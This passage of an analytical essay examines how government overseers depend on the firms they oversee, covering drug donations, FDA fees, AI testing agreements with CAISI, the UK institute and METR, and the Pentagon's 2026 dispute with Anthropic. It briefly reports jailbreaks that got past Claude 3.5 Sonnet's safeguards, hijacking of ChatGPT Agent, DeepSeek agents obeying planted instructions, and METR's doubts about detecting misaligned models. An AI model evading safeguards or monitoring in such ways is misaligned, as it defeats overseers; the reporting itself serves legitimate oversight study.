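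An NIH working group then investigated and found that staff at the NIH's alcohol research institute had been in frequent contact with the industry since 2013, apparently to persuade it to pay for the study, and that some of them had hidden this from colleagues. Staff had also given the eventual lead researcher an unfair advantage in the competition for the grant. The trial was too small and too short to detect an increase in cancer, so it could have shown the benefits of drinking while missing an important harm. The NIH ended it in June 2018.

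The foundation handled the companies' money, but the important conversations took place before the companies had given any. The working group mainly criticised the NIH's own staff, who wanted a study they couldn't otherwise afford. The officials knew what kind of trial the industry was likely to pay for, so nobody had to bribe them or ask for a favourable design. No pending regulation depended on the result, but government advice on drinking relies on research of this kind, and a finding that a daily drink is healthy would have been useful to the companies for years.

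Donations to the CDC Foundation are harder to judge. The journalist Jeanne Lenzer reported in the BMJ in 2015 that the drug company Genentech had given the foundation $600,000 in 2012 to help the CDC promote hepatitis testing and treatment. Genentech and its parent company, Roche, sold hepatitis C tests and drugs. Also in 2012, the CDC recommended a hepatitis C test for every American born between 1945 and 1965, which was likely to increase sales of both the tests and the drugs.

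The recommendation may still have been right. A separate expert panel, the US Preventive Services Task Force, backed testing for the same age group in 2013 and extended its advice to most adults in 2020. By then, new drugs could cure nearly all patients. Genentech may have paid the CDC to promote advice it would have given anyway. But the donation made it harder for outsiders to trust advice that was probably sound. Companies also have little reason to fund campaigns that would reduce their sales, so over time donations could affect which health problems the agency works on, even if each piece of advice is correct.

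### Pfizer's free vaccine

In October 2016 the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) turned down free pneumonia vaccine from Pfizer. The company had offered at least a million doses, with 100,000 available immediately, according to FiercePharma's *Here's why MSF turned away Pfizer's offer*. A million doses would have been enough for about 330,000 children at three doses each. Pneumonia was killing nearly a million children a year.

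In *There is no such a thing as “free” vaccines*, Cone (2016), the head of MSF's American branch, wrote that MSF had spent years asking the vaccine's only two manufacturers, Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), for a lower price, and that they had offered donations instead. He argued that donors often restrict which patients may receive a product and where, which can delay a vaccination campaign in an emergency. He also argued that a free supply gives other manufacturers less reason to enter the market, and lets a company defend high prices for everyone else by pointing to its generosity.

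Cone also warned that the donor can stop giving. Uganda was short of Diflucan, a drug for a form of meningitis, although Pfizer had promised to donate it. An agency relying on a one-dollar chatbot faces a similar risk, but it can usually afford a replacement, unlike many of the buyers MSF was worried about.

Pfizer replied that it "strongly disagrees" with MSF's policy and repeated its offer (Mukherjee, 2016, *Why Doctors Without Borders Is Rejecting 1 Million Free Vaccines From Pfizer*). The company said that donations were crucial in humanitarian crises. The Independent Institute's *Say What?! Global Charity Rejects Free Vaccines* called MSF's reasoning "convoluted". The case against refusing is that MSF was giving up vaccine it could have used at once for the chance of a better price later, and the children who might go without had no say in the decision.

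MSF had faced the same choice in 2014 and accepted a one-time donation from both companies, so that children would not go unvaccinated while the talks continued. Both companies promised to work on a longer-term solution, but neither cut its price for humanitarian groups for about the next two years. By contrast, a month after the refusal, Pfizer (2016) announced that it would sell the vaccine for humanitarian emergencies at its lowest global price, then $3.10 a dose. It also promised to donate the first year's proceeds to groups working in such emergencies.

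The different results of accepting and refusing cannot be credited to the refusal alone, because GSK had agreed in between to cut its own price. It did so in September, three weeks before MSF turned Pfizer down, and MSF (2016) immediately called on Pfizer to do the same. Pfizer therefore faced a cheaper rival and a public campaign as well as the refusal. The refusal probably helped, since a million free doses would have met much of MSF's immediate need and made its complaint about the price less urgent, but one case cannot show how much.

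MSF also got much less than it had asked for, which was a price of $5 per child for humanitarian groups and all developing countries. Three doses at the new price cost $9.30, and the offer covered only emergencies. MSF (2016) welcomed the reduction and asked both companies to extend it to all developing countries. Governments such as those of Jordan and the Philippines, which Cone had said could not afford the vaccine, would benefit only if they had an emergency.

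Pfizer's donation was an alternative to a more durable concession, a lower published price at which any eligible group could buy without asking for a favour. Pfizer chose who received the donation and how much they got. The donation wasn't strictly an alternative to regulation, because no government was threatening to make Pfizer lower its price.

### Merck's free ivermectin

Merck's ivermectin programme is a good reason not to treat every large donation as a tactic. Ivermectin treats river blindness, a parasitic disease spread by blackfly bites. After failing to find a government or aid agency that would buy the drug for the people who needed it, Merck promised in 1987 to give them as much as they needed for as long as they needed it.

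Nearly 40 years later the programme is still running. It has supplied billions of treatments and helped several countries eliminate the disease, beginning with Colombia in 2013. None of Cone's objections to Pfizer's offer applies well to Merck's donation. Merck set no end date, the patients were too poor to attract a competing manufacturer, and there were no price negotiations for the gift to interrupt.

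Merck's reputation improved, but there is little sign that regulators treated the company more gently as a result. In 2011 it agreed to pay $950 million to settle US criminal and civil claims over its marketing of the painkiller Vioxx. Goodwill might have reduced that sum or helped Merck in less visible decisions, but it didn't protect the company from prosecution. The people who benefited most from the programme lived far from the officials who regulated Merck's main business.

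### Was a rule on the table?

A donation may have taken the place of a binding or lasting measure if someone was asking for one when the company made its offer, and the request ended once the recipient accepted. Nobody was asking Merck for such a measure when it offered ivermectin. MSF was asking Pfizer for one on its vaccine, but kept asking after the 2014 donation. Microsoft's White House Offer fits this pattern better, because officials had asked for permanent security features and accepted a free year instead.

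A company can pass this test and still have influenced policy. No rule was under discussion when the drinks companies pledged money for the alcohol trial, and a donor may give early so that nobody proposes one. Answering yes to both questions also does not prove that the gift was harmful. The request may have failed for other reasons, or the gift may have been the better solution, since a voluntary programme can start in weeks while a rule may take years and fail in court. It therefore matters whether the gift covers the same people as the rule would have, and whether the donor can withdraw it.

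Most one-dollar AI deals don't take the place of a rule, because nobody was proposing a law that would make OpenAI give chatbots to federal agencies, but they may affect regulation in other ways. A legislature could, however, require developers to submit their models for pre-release testing. If developers already do so voluntarily, a law seems less urgent, even though they can stop when they disagree with the tester. Voluntary testing could also make a law more likely, because legislators would see that the tests are practical and would have a working system to make compulsory. The best evidence for either effect would be the reasons legislators gave for passing or dropping such a bill.

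## When oversight bodies rely on the firms they examine

A body that tests unreleased AI models depends on the developer from the start, so it cannot fall back on older methods the way a department can when it turns down a one-dollar chatbot.

### What a tester needs

Testers need a model some weeks before its release, because the public can already use any dangerous capability they discover afterwards. They often need a different version from the one customers will get. A finished model should refuse to help build a weapon, so testers need a copy without the refusals to find out whether it could help. Developers frequently give CAISI such copies, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses the centre.

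Running the tests also costs money. Suppose a tester has a model try each of 200 tasks ten times. At $5 an attempt, the bill is $10,000. If the tasks take hours and each attempt costs $100, the bill is $200,000, or 2% of CAISI's annual budget of $10 million. A developer can remove this cost by providing free credits.

Testers can learn from a company's documents what it already knows about the model, such as how it was trained and what the company's own tests found. The company's engineers can help testers work out whether a low score comes from a weak model or a badly configured test. A company that wants to be unhelpful can hand over the model without the documents or any help from its engineers.

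The developer usually supplies all of this for free, unless the model is one that anyone can download. The tester pays its own staff and designs its own tests.

### The US testing centre

CAISI's agreements with companies date from August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. Memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. By May 2026, when three more developers signed, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The government had also renegotiated the older agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the AI Action Plan.

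These agreements are voluntary, so a company can decline to sign one or decide how much to share. According to a House Science Committee hearing charter (2026), the centre's tasks include evaluating national security risks and serving as industry's main point of contact in government for AI testing. These roles conflict, because its small staff must keep the companies willing to talk while telling the rest of the government when their products are dangerous.

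*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The centre still published some results. In November 2024, three months after Anthropic signed, the centre and its British counterpart published a report on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, naming both the model and Anthropic. In most of the American team's tests, publicly known tricks got past the model's built-in safeguards.

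In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to pause publication of such reports while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre was still not publishing in November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News.

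The evidence suggests that the White House, not the companies, was responsible for the halt in reports. OpenAI had called for the centre to be strengthened just before the pause. A company might want a well-funded tester and still prefer it to report in private, but there is no sign that any developer asked for the reports to stop.

The centre has also moved closer to the White House. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its acting director also runs NIST. In October, the administration planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official cited problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the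 government might alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

CAISI could use more money, since its budget is about one-eighth of the British institute's. Kratsios told Congress in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors legislation to give the centre a basis in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Until Congress provides something like that, CAISI will find it hard to refuse free credits and help from companies' engineers.

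### The voluntary framework of 2026

The executive order that led to the pause, signed on 2 June 2026, asked agencies to design a new framework for examining models before release. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The NSA, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security lead the work. They only have to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, although NIST's centre already had the agreements and the experience.

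Under the order, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", so a company that offered three days would still be within its terms. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day window. Confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure terms protect what the companies hand over, and the order has no provision on publishing results. It also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

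In return, the framework lets companies work with the government to choose which partners receive early access. Officials may therefore be examining a model while planning its distribution with the developer.

The Congressional Research Service warned that voluntary review could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks. It also noted that participants might face more probing questions about their training data and their own security tests. The order provided no new money for this work.

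The US government finished the framework at the beginning of August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the framework would test the hacking abilities of advanced models, but officials described it only in general terms. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

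In August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of the participating companies. On 1 September it sued four federal bodies to enforce the request, according to its own account (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes the group's description of the framework as a "secret de facto regulatory regime".

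Two weeks later the government handed over 132 pages. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic who saw them, thought they revealed very little (Marcus 2026, in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the National Cyber Director's office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

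Some of this secrecy is sensible. A published hacking test would help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it. Companies also need to know that their trade secrets are safe. But these reasons don't apply to the names of the companies or the legal basis for the scheme. Without at least that information, nobody outside government can check whether the companies that gave the most access also received the mildest treatment.

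### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement. Ministers created it without legislation in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it has said from the start that it is not a regulator. It does not certify models as safe, and developers remain responsible for deciding whether to release them.

The weakness of this arrangement showed within months. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI and Meta had not let the institute test their next models before release, although leading companies had agreed to government testing at a summit the previous November. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Access has since improved a great deal without a law, which suggests that a capable tester can attract cooperation by being useful. The institute's larger budget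 helps because it pays for more researchers and more in-house computing.

The institute has been cautious about naming companies. Its results in May 2024 covered five models identified only by colours. A report in December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models but mostly gave combined or anonymous results. The institute found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, which is valuable to know, but customers could not use the report to choose a safer product. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to cooperate, and it also spares them the commercial pressure a bad result would create.

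### METR and other outside evaluators

METR, a California nonprofit that tests how well AI models can work on their own, does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it does accept free access and computing credits from them. Donations pay for its staff, so if METR lost a company's goodwill, it would have fewer models to test but could still pay salaries.

Access to a firm's information can still come at the expense of an evaluator's control over its own report. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI gave it sensitive information about how the company had trained and tested the model. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this in the report and said that none of its other published reports had needed such approval. Readers could therefore take the approval into account, though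 they had no way to know what METR would have written without it.

METR's October 2026 review of part of Anthropic's risk report is the best evidence that access supplied by a firm can lead to criticism the firm does not control. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

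Access made METR's criticism stronger. METR saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and they led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But outsiders cannot check those examples, and this is one review of a company that says it wants outside scrutiny. A developer that cared less about its reputation for safety might respond to a similar review by refusing the next one.

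Money from a developer can create problems that free access doesn't. Epoch AI, a research institute, built a difficult mathematics test called FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI, which also received most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract barred it from revealing the arrangement until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and reported that it had scored about 25% on the test. Epoch later apologised for not being more open. In April 2025 it tested the public version of o3 itself and published a score of about 10%. Epoch was thus willing to publish a result its funder would not have chosen, although the gap between the scores doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the model and the test conditions differed.

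Evaluators have been paid by the companies they assess for longer in cloud security than in AI. Companies that want approval from FedRAMP, the cloud security programme, hire outside firms to check their products. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that two such firms had recommended the disputed Microsoft product although they could not fully examine it. One of the firms denied this. GSA says the system creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors who meet ethical and contractual standards. But FedRAMP had created a private channel for assessors to raise concerns that they might leave out of official reports for fear of losing clients, which suggests that its own staff were less confident. Auditors' independence will soon matter more in AI, since six large companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026.

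### Access that a company can take away

A tester who relies on voluntary access has something to lose by publishing a harsh finding. Suppose it expects to test N more models from a company, and thinks that publishing the finding would raise the chance of losing all of them by p. If it values the publication as much as B future tests, it will publish only when

B > pN.

If the tester expects to examine ten future models (N) and publishing adds a 20% risk of losing access (p), the finding must be worth more than two tests to justify publication. A grave danger would easily meet that threshold, but the tester might report a smaller flaw only in a private letter to the company. If the tester could compel access, p would be zero and it could publish anything useful. The formula also implies that a long and productive relationship makes the tester more cautious, because N is larger.

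Relying on a company can weaken an oversight body's scrutiny of it even if nobody makes a threat. Staff may soften a sentence in a report, give the company another month to fix a problem, or avoid a test that they expect to cause trouble. These choices leave few traces, so the effect is hard to measure.

Withholding a finding can also be the right decision. Being able to run two more tests may protect the public better than publishing one embarrassing report about a minor flaw. But outsiders see neither the flaw nor the reasoning, so they can't tell whether the oversight body made a sensible compromise or was just timid.

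Withdrawing access also hurts the company, which keeps p down. Customers and journalists would ask what the company was hiding, and legislators might make the tests compulsory. The damage is probably greater for a company with a reputation for safety. It is probably smaller when few people know about the tests, so a secret framework weakens one of the tester's main protections.

CAISI's published work gives some support to this account. One of its most critical reports, in September 2025, was on the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks than agents built on leading American models. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the centre did not need the company's goodwill to test them or publish the results. But the AI Action Plan had required CAISI to examine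 Chinese models, so the report's critical tone could reflect politics rather than independence. The critical report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet also shows that the centre could criticise a company it depended on.

The case for accepting access is that regulators would know very little without it. In July 2025, OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. The centre's staff studied how it worked and later attacked the released version. They found two previously unknown security flaws which, combined with a way of hijacking the agent, could let an attacker take control of the computer it was using. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI also gave the British institute unreleased versions of its safeguards and a copy of the model that did not refuse requests, and the institute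 sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the protections against biological misuse.

OpenAI published this account and had an incentive to choose a success. But a regulator working only from press releases and the public product probably could not have done as well. Ignorance can also favour companies, because a legislature that doesn't know what a model can do may write a rule that misses the real danger or accept a company's assurance that no rule is needed.

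An oversight body can have both access and independence if the law requires companies to provide access. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and fine a developer that refuses. A reluctant company could still supply the bare minimum and make its engineers hard to reach, so some goodwill would remain useful.

Better tools could reduce the reasons for refusing. NIST's *Announcement* describes a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for secure computing between organisations. In principle, such software could let a tester run its questions on a company's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. This would protect the model and prevent the company from training on the test, but the company could still switch off access.

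### Research computing and the FDA's assistant

Regulators draw on the work of public researchers, who also depend on AI companies. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing power, data and models. Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and the effects of AI on society.

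A federal task force had estimated that the full resource would need $2.6 billion over six years. The pledges from Nvidia and Microsoft come to about 2% of that, enough to support a pilot but not to replace public funding. They helped start the project before Congress had fully funded it.

The pilot gives donors less influence than a testing agreement does. Its users don't regulate the donors, and many companies contribute, so a researcher who criticises one may be able to use another's equipment. The pilot is more likely to affect which questions researchers ask. Credits for using a finished model make it easy to study what the model does, but not how a company trained it. OpenAI's choice of topics shows that a donor can also direct research towards worthwhile subjects, including ones that may produce unwelcome findings about its own products.

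A regulator can also depend on an AI company for its daily work. In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff Elsa, an assistant that ran on Anthropic's Claude at launch. Staff could use it to summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and review plans for clinical trials. The FDA said the model did not train on data that drug companies submit. In July, employees told CNN that Elsa sometimes invented studies or misrepresented real ones. The agency said using it was voluntary.

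The FDA mainly regulates drugs, food and medical devices, so Elsa does not put it in CAISI's position. But Anthropic also sells Claude to drug companies, and the FDA regulates some medical software that uses AI, so the two are indirectly connected. An agency that relied on Claude to keep up with its workload would have reason to worry about a rule that made the model slower or more expensive, even if it had paid full price. The tool's mistakes could also affect decisions, since a bad summary of a drug's side effects might mislead a reviewer who had no view about Anthropic.

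### Drug companies' fees

The FDA has a much older form of dependence on industry, which researchers have studied for decades. Since 1992, drug companies have had to pay fees that help fund the review of their products. In the 2026 financial year, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. Fees now pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs.

In exchange, the FDA accepted deadlines. It aimed to act on priority applications within six months and on 90% of standard applications within 12 months, later shortened to 10. Rejecting a drug or asking for more information also counts as acting, so a deadline does not oblige the agency to approve anything.

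GAO found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The fees seem to have mattered mostly because they paid for more reviewers. Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues (2003) found that approval times depended on the number of staff, and saw no sign that staff paid from fees worked differently from staff paid by Congress.

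*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The first group had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of a new warning of the most serious kind. The withdrawal estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8, because few drugs are ever withdrawn. FDA staff challenged the study's data. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues published a fuller analysis that again linked approvals just before deadlines with more safety problems.

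A drug still under review near its deadline may be a harder case. But Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found a similar pattern unrelated to fees. Regulators in several countries approve more drugs in December and at the end of each month, and those drugs later have more reports of serious side effects. This suggests the cause is hurried work more than gratitude towards the companies that pay.

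Studies of the whole system differ on whether faster reviews made drugs less safe. GAO found that the share of new drugs withdrawn for safety reasons barely changed, from 3.10% in the eight years before the fees to 3.47% in the eight years after. Frank and colleagues (2014) counted serious new warnings as well as withdrawals, and estimated a rise from 21.2 to 26.7 per 100 drugs within 16 years of approval. Better monitoring could explain part of that increase. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost through drugs that were later withdrawn. By those estimates, the fees did far more good than harm, though a better-designed deadline might have kept most of the benefit with less harm.

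A fee gives an individual company much less influence than a gift does. The law sets who pays and how much, so a company can't withhold its fee over a past decision, and it owes the same amount whether the FDA approves or rejects its drug. Companies as a group have more influence, because Congress must renew the fees every five years and the FDA negotiates its performance goals with industry before each renewal. The FDA would lose most of its drug-review budget if the law lapsed, so it has good reason to reach an agreement.

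Fees alone would not solve an AI tester's main problem, which is getting access to the model and the information that goes with it. The FDA also relies on companies for evidence, since they run and pay for most of the trials it reviews. But a company that withholds its trial data can't sell the drug, whereas an AI developer that declines a voluntary test loses only the benefits of taking part.

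## Defence and cyber-security partnerships

Dependence should protect an AI company more in defence than anywhere else, because an army that loses a supplier may lose a system in the middle of an operation, whereas a testing body that loses a developer's cooperation loses information. But governments also have their strongest powers over suppliers in defence, and in 2026 the Pentagon used them against Anthropic.

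### When a sanction costs more than it prevents

A government that weighs costs and benefits will punish a supplier only if

H > E + L.

H is the harm that the sanction would prevent, E is the cost of enforcement, and L is the expected cost of losing the supplier's service. L = qC, where q is the probability that the sanction ends the service and C is the cost of doing without it. A ban makes q equal to 1, while a fine usually leaves it close to 0. C rises with the government's dependence on the service.

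In a hypothetical case, a defence ministry discovers that its AI supplier has been faking security checks. Banning the supplier would prevent $30 million of harm, and the case would cost $4 million. In the first year, replacing the supplier would cost $10 million, so a ban would cost $14 million and be worthwhile. Three years later, the supplier's model runs in dozens of systems and replacing it would cost $40 million. A ban would then cost $44 million, more than the harm it would prevent, so the ministry does not punish the same offence.

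The ministry could still fine the supplier. If there is a 10% chance that the supplier responds by leaving, the expected cost of replacing it (L) is $4 million and the total cost is $8 million. That is worth paying if the fine prevents as much harm as the ban would have. If keeping a second supplier ready cut the cost of replacement to $15 million, a ban would cost $19 million and make sense again.

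The inequality treats the government as one decision-maker, but the consequences often fall on different agencies. An environmental regulator that bans an oil company doesn't have to find fuel for the navy. A defence ministry deciding for itself will give L a lot of weight and may give too little to harm to the public.

### How the US treats its large contractors

US agencies can suspend a company from new federal contracts during an investigation, or debar it, usually for up to three years. Because these measures are meant to protect the government rather than punish the company, a company can often avoid them by showing that it has dismissed the people responsible and fixed the problem. Agencies can normally let existing contracts run, and can make exceptions when they have a compelling reason to buy from an excluded company. Officials therefore have plenty of room to consider what their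 agencies would lose by excluding a supplier.

Large contractors have rarely lost the right to sell to the US government. In 2002 the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group campaigning for tougher enforcement, looked at 43 of the government's top contractors, which had paid about $3.4 billion in fines, settlements and restitution since 1990. A settlement doesn't prove an offence, but agencies had suspended only one of the 43, for five days.

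Some later cases were tougher. In 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing units for 20 months because Boeing had obtained documents from its rival Lockheed Martin while competing to launch military satellites. The Air Force also moved about $1 billion of launches to Lockheed, though it waived the suspension for some other launches. The Environmental Protection Agency suspended IBM for about a week in 2008, and BP from November 2012 to March 2014 after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. BP's existing contracts to supply the military with fuel continued. In Boeing's case the government had another supplier, and in BP's the agency that imposed the suspension didn't need the fuel. Both facts fit the inequality, although two cases are too few to test it.

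Pentagon figures reported to Congress in 2011 suggest that large contractors are more likely to face civil judgments for fraud, and small ones criminal convictions. Between 2007 and 2009 the department spent $270 billion, an average of about $3 billion each, with 91 contractors that had civil fraud judgments of more than $1 million against them. It spent $682 million, or about $23 million each, with 30 contractors convicted of criminal fraud. Prosecutors may have been more lenient with the companies the Pentagon needed most. But a company with billions of dollars in contracts also has more opportunities for a million-dollar dispute, and a small firm is more likely to have an owner who personally committed the fraud.

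In a 1999 study in the *Journal of Political Economy*, the economists Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Valaria Vendrzyk measured how contractors' share prices moved when news broke of a procurement fraud investigation or charge. Share prices reflect what investors expect a company to lose, including future contracts. Companies among the top 100 defence contractors lost much less than smaller ones, and Karpoff and colleagues concluded that influential contractors are punished lightly. Part of the gap may arise because a fraud of a given size is a smaller share of a large company's value.

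Contractors still get fined. GAO reported in 2010 on the 50 largest wage-and-hour violations and the 50 largest workplace safety penalties of the previous five years. Almost two-thirds of the first group and almost 40% of the second involved companies that later received new federal contracts. Labour regulators had acted against these companies and other agencies kept buying from them, which is roughly what the inequality predicts. None of this research compares contractors with similar companies that committed the same offence but sell nothing to the government, so it cannot separate the effect of dependence from the effects of good lawyers and large compliance departments.

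### Military contracts and reserve officers

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed paid contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, though a company might receive much less. Unlike a gift, a paid contract gives officials little reason to feel grateful. It can make them just as dependent on the company, but the company would also lose income if the contract ended.

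*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) describes Anthropic's agreement as a two-year prototype deal under "other transaction" authority, which lets the Pentagon work outside the normal procurement rules. The two sides have to negotiate their own restrictions and dispute process. Tillipman calls this "regulation by contract". Congress has passed few rules on how the military may use AI, so the limits depend heavily on what each supplier can negotiate. A supplier with a strong bargaining position therefore has influence over the rules without needing to lobby.

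In June 2025 the Army also commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, who had left OpenAI and was advising another AI company. They advise the Army part-time on technology, and it said they would stay out of projects that could benefit their companies. The same advice would cost the Army far more from a consultancy. The obvious risk is that officers will treat a supplier's executive as a colleague and ask fewer questions about the supplier. But Army officers don't regulate AI companies, so this could affect regulation only by changing the Pentagon's views on what civilian agencies should do.

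### Security models for defenders

Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives defenders credits for Mythos Preview, is much closer to a gift. Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders, comes with a $1 billion commitment. Any part of such a commitment made in credits costs the company less than its face value, because the company values the credits at its own prices.

An agency that relied on Mythos would have good reason to oppose any penalty that might end the arrangement, since it could not buy such a model elsewhere. But this dependence is limited. Flaws that defenders have already fixed stay fixed if the company withdraws the model, so the agency loses only future discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI also both offer help, so an agency that falls out with one may be able to turn to the other.

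A model that is good at finding flaws is also dangerous in the wrong hands, which gives the government more reason to control the company. In the inequality, this capability raises both L and H. A court had blocked the White House's ban on Anthropic's products, and in June 2026 federal agencies were asking for Mythos but had no guidance from the White House on using it, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*. Two weeks later, parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The government was evidently willing to take a valuable tool away from its own intelligence staff. In the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's most advanced models.

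### The limits Anthropic wanted

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic was the first frontier lab on the government's classified networks, largely through Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform that analyses intelligence and suggests targets. Anthropic had loosened its normal terms for national security customers but still barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

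In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days. His strategy memo also favoured models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary, criticises the memo for treating testing and security approvals as obstacles that a new Barrier Removal Board could waive. The Pentagon was therefore loosening its own controls while demanding that Anthropic give up its controls.

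The capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, by US forces on 3 January had made the disagreement worse. Anthropic reportedly raised concerns with Palantir about how US forces had used Anthropic's technology, though it later suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, took the concerns as a sign that Anthropic might stop its software from working, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

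On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses". Amodei refused on 26 February. He argued that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. Anthropic also said AI wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Shortly after the deadline, Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for products that an adversary might use for spying or sabotage. He also declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). This went far beyond cancelling a contract, because most large companies that might buy Claude also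 sell something to the military.

### Seven months to remove Claude

The military kept using Claude after the ban. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) cites a CBS News report that US forces had used it in operations against Iran. According to the Washington Post, Maven was using Claude to propose targets there. This didn't breach Trump's order, which gave the military six months to phase Claude out, but the government was relying in a war on a product it had just called a threat to national security. Removing a risky component suddenly can be more dangerous than removing it slowly, so the two positions are less contradictory than they sound.

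The Post also reported that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. Anthropic did not threaten to do this. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Amodei offered to help with a smooth transition and said it was a priority that troops not lose important tools during major combat.

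On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by early September. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon finished by early October, roughly a month late. A Korean summary of the BBC's reporting attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude (정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

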